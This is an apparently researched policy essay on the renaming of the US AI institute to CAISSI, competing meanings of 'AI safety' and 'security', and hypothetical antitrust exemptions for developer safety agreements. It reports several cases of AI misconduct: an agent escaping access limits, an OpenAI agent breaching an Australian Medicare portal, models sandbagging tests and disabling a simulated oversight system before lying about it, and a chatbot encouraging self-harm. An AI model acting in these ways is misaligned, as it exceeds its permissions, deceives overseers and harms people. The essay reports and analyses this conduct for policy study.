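On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The next day NIST edited *Super intelligence*, its general web page on the subject, which dates from 2017. By 16 October the institute was using its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's CAISSI wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA).

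This time the task list barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists Lutnick's functions almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other difference is that CAISSI now works with "NIST staff", where the 2025 text named a particular NIST laboratory. The institute still tests the same commercial models as before, although its new name might suggest that it deals only with machines more intelligent than people.

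Its agreements with companies also survived. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, published in October 2026. The questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the aim is to measure how far a model could help a novice. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best at about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so the project dealt with one of the weapons risks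 on Lutnick's list throughout, from its start under the institute's first name to its completion under the third.

The October document shows a larger change, which the task list does not reflect. In it, NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. For example, a company might ask an agent to fix a software fault, and the agent might get around a restriction on its internet access and open an account with an outside service. That could count as a control incident if the action was significant, even if nobody outside the company was harmed and staff could shut the agent down at once. It would not count if the main cause was a hacker's hidden instruction, because the agent would then be following an adversary's instructions. The term is therefore wider than loss of control,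 because it includes cases where the operators can still stop the system.

The document recommends ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test such agents. Companies should give an agent only the access it needs and watch for ways it could copy a model's weights. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses, and build a way to shut agents down quickly. After an incident, they should notify the government, tell anyone affected and share information publicly.

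This work began while the institute was still CAISI, so the third name did not prompt it. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) introduced the problem in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. Cihon worked for CAISI and Raunak for another part of NIST. They cited the 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the administration had told NIST to help prepare for AI failures. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report that November, and by then NIST had changed "AI" to "SI" in the title. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". By 2026 companies were reporting agents that had escaped their restrictions, so this danger had become demonstrable in Lutnick's sense.

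### Directors, money and publishing

The institute had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, then reversed its decision, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that the White House pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST.

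Fall may not have been forced out. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns, but PYMNTS relayed a report that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The evidence of political interference is much stronger for Burns.

The institute also has little money. An Associated Press investigation from November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million, though the two figures may count different things. IFP estimates that the institute would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the AI Action Plan gave it in this area. On either figure, the administration has added duties much faster than funds.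 The institute began with about $10 million, so the shortage dates back to when it had its first name.

In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which gave the National Security Agency part of the work on frontier models. The agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a way for developers to submit them voluntarily for review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The administration finished its framework for this testing in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities. CAISI's mission had not changed, but other agencies were taking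 on related work.

The halt in publishing began around the same time. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the June order into effect. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director and the White House's science adviser about the halt, and in a statement from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) he asked for CAISI to resume publishing its evaluations. In August Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and to explain reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He complained in particular that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. If he was right,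 the halt was blocking one of the tasks that Lutnick had added.

The halt was partial. CAISSI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The October guidance on incidents was public. In late November, CAISSI asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. The AP's statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The reported order concerned assessments of particular models, and it is unclear whether officials lifted it for GLM-5.2 or made an exception for a Chinese product.

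A guide to good testing can't replace these reports because it doesn't show which models passed. Suppose developers A and B had agreed not to release their models until the institute published a report that both models had passed its bioweapons test. If officials had stopped the report, both developers would have had to keep waiting or abandon the agreement, even though neither the test nor the institute's mission had changed.

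### Closer to the White House

The AP also reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI.

The institute never had much formal independence, although the AP calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The president appoints the commerce secretary, who can direct its work, and no statute protects its director or its right to publish. A bill in Congress would write the institute into law. In practice, its technical staff had some distance from the president's political advisers because they worked inside a measurement agency with a long scientific reputation. The reported arrangement reduces that distance without changing the institute's name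 or published duties.

Critics of the arrangement told the AP that officials might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry, even on subjects as serious as bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do such work. Others thought being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Their case is reasonable, because an office with $10 million, no permanent director and no part in Gold Eagle lacked influence, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if nobody with power reads it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's directors could write directly to the prime minister about losing control of AI, and the public could read the letter.

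So far there is more evidence for the critics' view. The White House reportedly removed a director over his former employer, and administration officials reportedly stopped the institute's reports on models, both before the new reporting line became public. There is no sign yet of the extra money. None of this proves that anyone has changed a finding, nor did the AP report that. But if staff report informally, people outside government may be unable to tell whether a missing report was unfinished, classified or unwelcome.

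## What "AI safety" has been taken to cover, and how its political meaning moved

Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names but kept most of the associated tests. These choices are compatible because people use "AI safety" for at least four different aims, and politicians turned against some of them much more than others. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support but people define differently.

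### Four uses of the term

In its narrowest sense, "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Biden's Executive Order 14110 describes these risks clearly in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks on many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

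Suppose a model correctly tells an adult with some training how to make a nerve agent. This is a safety failure only because he might use the answer to harm other people. The product worked, the user got what he wanted, and the answer was unbiased.

"Safety" can also mean reliability, meaning that a product does what it should in ordinary use. In the same order, Biden wanted testing to help ensure that AI systems "function as intended". A bookkeeping program that misreads invoices and pays a supplier twice is unreliable, even though nobody has attacked it and no life is at risk.

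Many parents and state legislators use "AI safety" to mean protecting users, above all children. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which President Trump signed in December 2025, refers to "child safety protections" without defining them. A companion chatbot that carries on a romantic conversation with a twelve-year-old would clearly be unsafe in this sense, even though it may work as its developer intended and poses no danger to the wider world.

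The broad use of "AI safety" covers bias, misinformation and privacy. The British government's 2023 founding paper defines it best, since it counted social harms from AI as safety problems. A lender's model might predict defaults accurately but charge more to people from mostly Black neighbourhoods. This would be a safety problem under the British definition, even though nobody is in physical danger.

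Biden's order dealt with nearly all of this, but not all of it under "safety". The first of its eight principles, that AI must be "safe and secure", covered testing, reliability and national security dangers. Discrimination, consumer protection and privacy each had their own principle, and none of the eight mentioned children. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. Until NIST wrote guidance, those reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events.

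Biden's order nevertheless made bias part of safety testing. It defines "AI red-teaming" as structured testing for flaws in a system, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". A lawyer could therefore quote the order to support either a narrow or a broad reading of "safety".

### Who attached which meaning

According to Axios, the phrase "AI safety" came into use around 2014 among researchers who feared that an advanced AI would develop its own aims, deceive people and destroy civilisation. Police forces, lenders and employers then began to use AI, and ethics specialists and social researchers warned that biased programs could deny people a loan, a job or their freedom. When ChatGPT arrived in 2022, millions of people began questioning models trained on much of the internet, including its lies and abuse. Retraining the models to be accurate would have taken months and a lot of money,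 so companies added "guardrails", partial fixes that reduced false, biased or hateful text.

The guardrails probably did the most to change the term's politics, because ordinary users could see them in a chatbot's refusals, whereas few people outside a laboratory have seen a model tested for knowledge of nerve agents. Developers' efforts to stop image generators from showing every professional as white could also produce pictures of America's founders as Black. Many on the right took such pictures as proof that the companies had built their politics into the product.

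Elon Musk led an effort to redefine "AI safety" as removing limits on what a model may say. He argued in 2024 that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect. By then, "AI safety" could mean either adding a speech filter or removing one, depending on who used the term.

### From Biden's order to "woke AI"

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as part of a wider order of rescissions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to increase American dominance in AI. In it he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025), and he mentioned no other fault in AI systems. He told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted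 with the new policy.

Vice President JD Vance delivered the same message at the Paris summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He gave two separate arguments for this.

One of Vance's concerns was speech. He complained of image generators that showed George Washington as Black, and promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' right to free speech. His other concern was competition. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. It is fair to ask the same about developers A and B, since they are established companies and would be asking Congress for legal protection in the name of safety.

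Vance rejected only part of what people call safety, keeping child protection and some of the concern with catastrophe. He wanted the internet to be "a safe place", but said that preventing a predator from preying on a child is different from preventing an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also promised to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten "all of our people". Supporters simplified his position. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting regulation that was both "risk-averse" and "speech-limiting", as if caution about AI and control of speech were the same policy.

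In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Trump wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies pose "an existential threat to reliable AI". He used the language of catastrophe and reliability to attack measures companies had adopted against bias. One of his examples was a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

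The order applies only to government purchases, and Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market. A company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing the value judgments built into its model, for instance by showing the agency its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In his December 2025 order, Trump went further and criticised a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", saying it might force models to give false answers.

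Both administrations treated bias in AI as a problem, but they defined it differently. Biden's officials worried about models that treated job applicants differently by race, while Trump's worried about models that changed the race of historical figures, and suspected that rules against discrimination were themselves a source of bias. If Congress had exempted agreements "to reduce bias in AI systems", A and B could have cited official usage from 2023 to defend jointly adopting a filter, and official usage from late 2025 to defend jointly removing it.

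### Safety and censorship

The critics' argument about who decides what is "safe" is stronger than their argument from pictures of a Black George Washington, which are embarrassing but a weak reason to distrust a whole field. To make a model refuse to explain nerve agents, a developer trains it to recognise the subject and decline to discuss it. The same training works for a disputed claim about a vaccine or an election. If the government can delay a model until it is "safe", whoever defines that word has a say in what the model may tell the public.

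Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* argues that researchers who fear extinction provide "intellectual cover" for censorship, whether or not they want it. On this view, a demand to moderate AI's answers looks like a reasonable compromise next to a demand to stop building AI altogether.

The argument applies whichever party holds power. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes critics who feared that the Trump administration would use a licensing scheme to block models it considered "woke". Someone who would trust neither Biden nor Trump with that power has a consistent and rather strong position.

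An antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements would make the problem worse. At present, if one company's model won't discuss a subject, its users can try a competitor's. They would lose that alternative if the two companies could lawfully agree, as a safety measure, on a list of claims that neither model would repeat. Under the broad use of "AI safety", this would count as an AI safety agreement.

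People who have always used "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe can reply that they never asked for any of this. They want to know whether a model can help someone kill thousands of people, for example by giving instructions for a nerve agent, or whether it might escape its operators' control. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's view of race or vaccines. The confusion has also hurt these people, because a voter who knows "safety" mainly as a chatbot's refusal to tell a rude joke may think a warning about pandemics is more of the same.

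A philosopher writing in the Miami Herald argues that the administration discredits even the rules companies set for themselves by treating safety standards as ideological rather than as engineering decisions.

The reply is right about aims but less convincing about methods, because developers can use the same training to block a recipe for a weapon or an unwelcome opinion. Governments had also already made the connection that the critics draw. British ministers included misinformation among the subjects of their new safety institute, and Biden's definition of red-teaming covered discriminatory outputs as well as dangerous ones. Most of the critics' objection would not apply to an agreement limited to weapons and loss of control, but it would apply to an exemption for "AI safety" in general, because nothing in the phrase excludes opinions.

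### Child safety kept its support

Many Republicans defended "safety" in a different sense from the one the administration was attacking. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the opposition that followed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both opposed it too.

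Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years and adding exemptions. The compromise collapsed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The lopsided vote probably didn't reflect support for a single idea. The governors' letter was about states' power to protect their citizens, and other opponents were concerned about copyright, jobs or religion. But children were the example that opponents on both sides could use. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that favours caution, told Woolf that the movement's concerns fall into "two big buckets", acute harms and long-term threats to existence, and that state legislators were working on the acute harms. Adam Raine died by suicide at sixteen. In September 2025 his parents, who are suing OpenAI, told Congress that a chatbot had encouraged him.

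In December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, but not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety. Of Trump's orders on AI from January, July and December 2025 and June 2026, this is the only one that uses the word "safety" in its own provisions, and it uses the word only about children.

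### The danger returns as "security"

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It opens by criticising burdensome regulation, then sets up a National Security Agency review of frontier models that resembles Biden-era policy. The agency decides which models to cover through classified tests of their cyberattack capabilities. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose partners for early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

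*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the order as part of "an apparent shift" from safety to security. It gives alignment with human values as an example of safety and protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security. That example of security fits the parts of the order about the theft of American technology and the defense of government networks, but not the testing, which measures what a model could do to other people's computers. Biden had named the same danger in his definition of a dual-use model, and the report notes that some of the new tasks resemble his.

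The two orders differ more in scope and force than in their underlying concern. Trump's threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone, while Biden's definition also covered weapons and the evasion of human control. Biden required companies to report test results, whereas Trump made participation voluntary and added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. In practice, though, the Trump administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which went well beyond a reporting requirement.

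Reliability also returned to official language that week, when Trump told the agencies concerned, in a memorandum of 5 June on AI for national security, to make sure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The ability to steer and control a system is close to the opposite of loss of control. The instruction covers only the government's own systems, but it is hard to see why a quality that is an engineering requirement in a military model should be considered ideological in a commercial one.

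### From "hoax" to guardrails

In September 2026, Trump's dispute with the AI companies turned to catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just called for slower development, warning that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. On 13 September, in Ireland, Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

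Trump was much harsher the next day, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that he put the warnings in the same class as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Yet in the same series of posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He evidently thought an AI company could do something dangerous enough to need stopping, though he mocked people who said so.

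In these posts, Trump denied the danger that the first users of the term "AI safety" had in mind, whereas in 2025 Vance and the order on "woke AI" had objected mainly to control of speech and to regulation that favoured incumbents. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already encouraged this view by describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

Trump's position then softened, though not steadily. On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). By 9 November he was saying that the risks could be managed, and he sounded open to guardrails (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he again opposed international rules (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI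 regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He had moved from denying the risk to disputing who should manage it, but he had not committed to any particular guardrail.

The public had been worried about AI for some time. In 2025 Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that polling showed that Americans, both Republicans and Democrats, were "overwhelmingly nervous about AI".

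Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the gap between China, where 83% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and the United States, where 39% did. The gap alone doesn't show what caused it, because Chinese and American respondents differ in many ways besides their exposure to American advocacy groups.

Such polls also don't show what people understand by "AI safety". A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction could both tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good, so the polls are poor evidence for any one definition. The figures do suggest that Trump's "hoax" line was at odds with the views of much of the public, but they are months older than his posts.

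### Which uses gained and which lost

The table shows how the US government responded to each use of "AI safety" after Biden left office. It splits the catastrophe category in two because officials treated weapons and cyberattacks very differently from loss of control.

| Use of "AI safety" | Official favor | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing weapons and cyberattacks | Kept under the name of security; work on cyberattacks expanded | June 2025; June 2026 |
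| Preventing loss of control | Lost, then partly regained | Absent from Lutnick's list in June 2025; back in agency guidance in October 2026 |
| Reliability | Kept, with a new stress on truthfulness and neutrality | July 2025; June 2026 |
| Protecting children | Gained | Summer and December 2025 |
| Preventing discrimination and misinformation, and protecting privacy | Lost; "ideological bias" took the place of discrimination | January to July 2025 |

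Loss of control is the least settled of these. The agencies published their guidance on AI agents that exceed their limits weeks after the president called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so official usage in autumn 2026 varied from one official to another. In Britain, emphasis shifted from bias toward loss of control after February 2025.

A and B's bioweapons test is in the group that both governments supported throughout, but by the end of 2025 the president used the word "safety" in executive orders only when referring to children.

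## Safety and security as concepts, tested on hard cases

Engineers had an established distinction between "safety" and "security" long before AI institutes used either word in their names. Safety concerns harm from accidents, malfunctions or foreseeable use, while security concerns harm from an adversary who intends it. A dam that cracks after heavy rain has a safety problem, and one whose floodgates a saboteur can open has a security problem, even if both would flood the same village.

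*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI and illustrates it with a message that may change in transit. If the danger is random noise on the line, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and the recipient can recalculate it to detect a change. A checksum won't expose an eavesdropper who alters the message, because she can calculate a new one too. To detect her changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems need different tools because an adversary, unlike noise, adapts to a defence.

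One paper defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". An attack requires a valuable asset, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. On this view, bias and misaligned objectives (goals that differ from those the developers intended) are safety matters, while stealing a model or deliberately misusing it is a security matter.

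"National security" concerns whom a harm threatens, normally the state or its population as a whole, rather than how the harm arises. A faulty update that disables a country's missile-warning radar threatens national security even though no enemy is involved. A burglar who steals one laptop breaches someone's security but does not threaten national security. Safety and national security overlap in the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gave the US institute the job of "safety testing" and listed chemical weapons and system autonomy among the risks to test for.

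### Disagreements among the definitions

Deliberate misuse is the hardest case to classify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It uses "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack on the system or a leak of its source code. Biden's memorandum makes the same distinction, with "AI safety" covering malicious use, accidents and unintended behaviour, and "AI security" meaning the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and damage. Lin and colleagues cite the 2025 edition of the report as an example of this broad use of "safety", which they think can obscure the difference between problems that need different experts.

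NIST's technical glossary contains rival definitions of security. One is "protection against intentional subversion or forced failure". Another, from the same NIST publication, is "freedom from those conditions that can cause loss of assets with unacceptable consequences", which requires no adversary and so would cover a flood in a server room. NIST's engineering definition of safety is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property, equipment or the environment. NIST warns readers of its glossary not to treat the entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions, and opposing counsel could cite that warning against a lawyer who quoted whichever entry helped the client.

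Writers also disagree about whether AI safety includes fairness. Cisco (2025), the networking company, says that people still define safety and security inconsistently. Its own definition of AI safety includes behaving ethically, fairly and in line with human values, while NIST's list of injuries does not include unfairness.

### Six cases

| Case | Safety | Security | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
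| A person plans a biological attack with a model's help | Yes, if safety includes misuse | Yes, if security includes misuse | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare portal | Yes under most definitions, but not clearly under NIST's | Yes for the portal's operator; disputed for the developer | Doubtful |
| A model deceives its testers | Yes | Only on a broad reading | Depends on what the test is for |
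| Someone steals a model's weights | Not in itself | Yes | Yes, if a foreign state gets them |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Yes | No | No |
| A hiring tool is biased | Disputed | No | No |

A man who asks a model how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen threatens the public at large, so "national security" plainly covers his case. "Safety" and "security" are harder to apply. Bengio and colleagues would call this a safety risk from malicious use. Lin and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a security problem, but their formal definition concerns attacks on the AI system, and this man may have simply asked and received an answer. They list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" among a chatbot's safety tasks and resisting jailbreaks among its security tasks. By that list, giving him the recipe would be a safety failure if the model gave it freely and a security failure if he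 had to trick the model first.

This affects the agreement between developers A and B, who promised not to release their models until both passed a bioweapons test. A sensible test would measure what bioweapons information each model contains and how well its safeguards resist a determined user. On Lin and colleagues' account, the first measurement looks more like safety and the second more like security, so an exemption that used only one of those words might protect only half of the test.

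The Medicare breach was harder to classify because nobody had asked for it. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, in June 2026. The agent accessed public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

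Officials were angry that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and that three other government systems may have been compromised. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) showed delays in Canberra too.

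This was a security breach for the people running the portal, who had to find and close the vulnerability and work out which files the agent had read, just as they would after an attack by a criminal. For OpenAI, it was a system doing something its operators had not intended, which most writers on AI would call a safety failure. The incident had two of the three elements of an attack, the files and the vulnerability, but no adversary unless the agent itself counts as one.

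NIST's engineering definitions may not cover this breach. Reading non-public files does not kill or injure anyone or obviously damage property, so the breach might not be a safety failure. If security means protection against "intentional subversion", and nobody intended to subvert anything, it might not be a security failure either. A drafter who borrowed both definitions could write "safety and security" and still leave out one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. NIST's wider definition of security would cover the breach, because the portal's files were no longer confidential, whatever the cause. "National security" is a poor fit because a statistics portal is not a defence system, although the same behaviour in a military network would easily qualify.

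Deceiving testers is a safety problem even before it hurts anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In another experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. If A's model behaved this way in the bioweapons test, A and B could both keep the exact terms of their promise and still release a dangerous product.

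An attacker who tampered with the model's training could also cause a low score of this kind, which would make it a security problem by any definition. The testers may see exactly the same behaviour in both cases, and A and B cannot know when they sign their agreement which cause they will be dealing with. It would be strange for the legality of the test to depend on the cause. Whether national security is at stake depends on what the model conceals, since knowledge of pathogens matters to the state in a way that a weakness in French grammar doesn't.

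The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, groups deception, self-replication and loss of control as "catastrophic and existential risks", separate from misuse and crime. It does this without addressing what causes them. The grouping is sensible for setting priorities, but it sorts some risks by potential severity and others by who causes them, so it would not settle a dispute over the word "security".

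Theft of a model's weights is the easy case for "security" because someone deliberately takes a valuable asset. The Biden administration also treated foreign acquisition of American AI secrets as a national security matter, and named weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would make a model's abilities much cheaper to recreate. Theft by a domestic rival would usually be a commercial crime, not a national security matter. Either theft becomes a safety matter later if the thief removes the model's safeguards and someone uses it to hurt people.

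An exemption for "AI security" would therefore most clearly cover joint work to prevent theft. That work is useful, but the companies already have good reason to do it because it protects their own property. It has little to do with A and B's promise to delay their models, for which they most need legal protection.

The chatbot that encourages self-harm is just as clearly a safety case. A lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot is foreseeable use, and death and injury come first on NIST's list. The harm doesn't threaten the state, and nobody has attacked the system. The case is harder if the chatbot first refuses and the teenager gets around the refusal by claiming to be writing a novel. Lin and colleagues count bypassing a chatbot's filters in order to misuse it as a security matter. Applied mechanically, this would make the victim the adversary. A judge would probably reject that result,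 but it shows how badly the test of intent works when someone defeats a safeguard meant to protect them.

A biased hiring tool is a matter of "security" or "national security" only if someone has rigged it on purpose. Whether it is a matter of "safety" depends on how broadly one reads the term. Lin and colleagues include bias, as does Cisco, but NIST's engineering definition leaves it out because losing a job opportunity is not an injury or damage to property. Biden's memorandum could support either reading. It says that safety testing should, as appropriate, address discrimination and bias, but a section a few pages later lists "discrimination and bias" separately from "risks to physical safety".

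### Loss of control without a human attacker

Suppose A and B make a second agreement, under which neither releases its model until both models pass a test of whether they break out of their operators' restrictions. Suppose also that Congress has exempted "AI security agreements" without elaborating. An agent that escapes may find a flaw in a network, use a password it was never meant to have and copy files to an outside server, as a human intruder would, but no human intruder is involved.

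Customers suing over the delay could cite good authorities to argue that this is not security. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives under safety. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, and their definition of security covers interference with the AI system, not what the system does to others. Biden's memorandum uses "AI security" in much the same way.

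The best official support for the opposite reading comes from the US institute. In January 2026, while it was still called CAISI, it asked the public how to make AI agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers attacks on agents and deliberately planted backdoors. It also covers the risk that "uncompromised models" could threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information and systems, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. NIST said on its website that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The Medicare breach, which happened five months later, fits this description well.

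The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise counts accidental harm from misaligned agents as part of agent security. The replies to CAISI's request for information offer less direct support for this usage. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents present new security threats and that existing cybersecurity practices need adapting. A and B could plausibly tell a judge that security includes loss of control, because many computer security professionals already use the term that way.

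CAISI's usage would still be an awkward basis for an exemption. The request covered agents that can act on the outside world and expressly excluded feedback on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks. The same notice refers readers to other NIST guidance on such attacks, so NIST did not mean that they have nothing to do with security. But when Britain's technology secretary renamed the UK institute eleven months earlier, his main example of a security risk was a person using AI to attack others. A drafter who wrote only "AI security" would leave a court to choose between the two usages. US courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so A's lawyers would have to assume that the court might choose the usage that excluded their test.

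"Safety" fits the second agreement better than the first. Lin and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues and Biden's memorandum all apply the word to models that act against their developers' intentions, but Lin and colleagues would class stopping a would-be terrorist as mostly security work. "Safety and security" would probably cover both tests. It could also cover the hiring tool, and therefore agreements about what models may say, which critics of "AI safety" fear.

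"National security" would have the advantage of excluding most of those agreements while still covering the bioweapons test. But it would cover the test for escaping restrictions only if the possible escape was serious enough to threaten the country, and A and B might not know whether it was until they had run the test.

### The model as its own adversary

Some security specialists think that even cases that seem to lack an adversary have one, because the model itself can fill that role. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They argue that government agencies should treat AI models in sensitive work as they treat employees with security clearances. They describe an insider as having authorised access to something important and taking actions that can damage national security. Agencies have long accepted that an insider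 may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so they can treat a model as an insider without deciding whether it has intentions.

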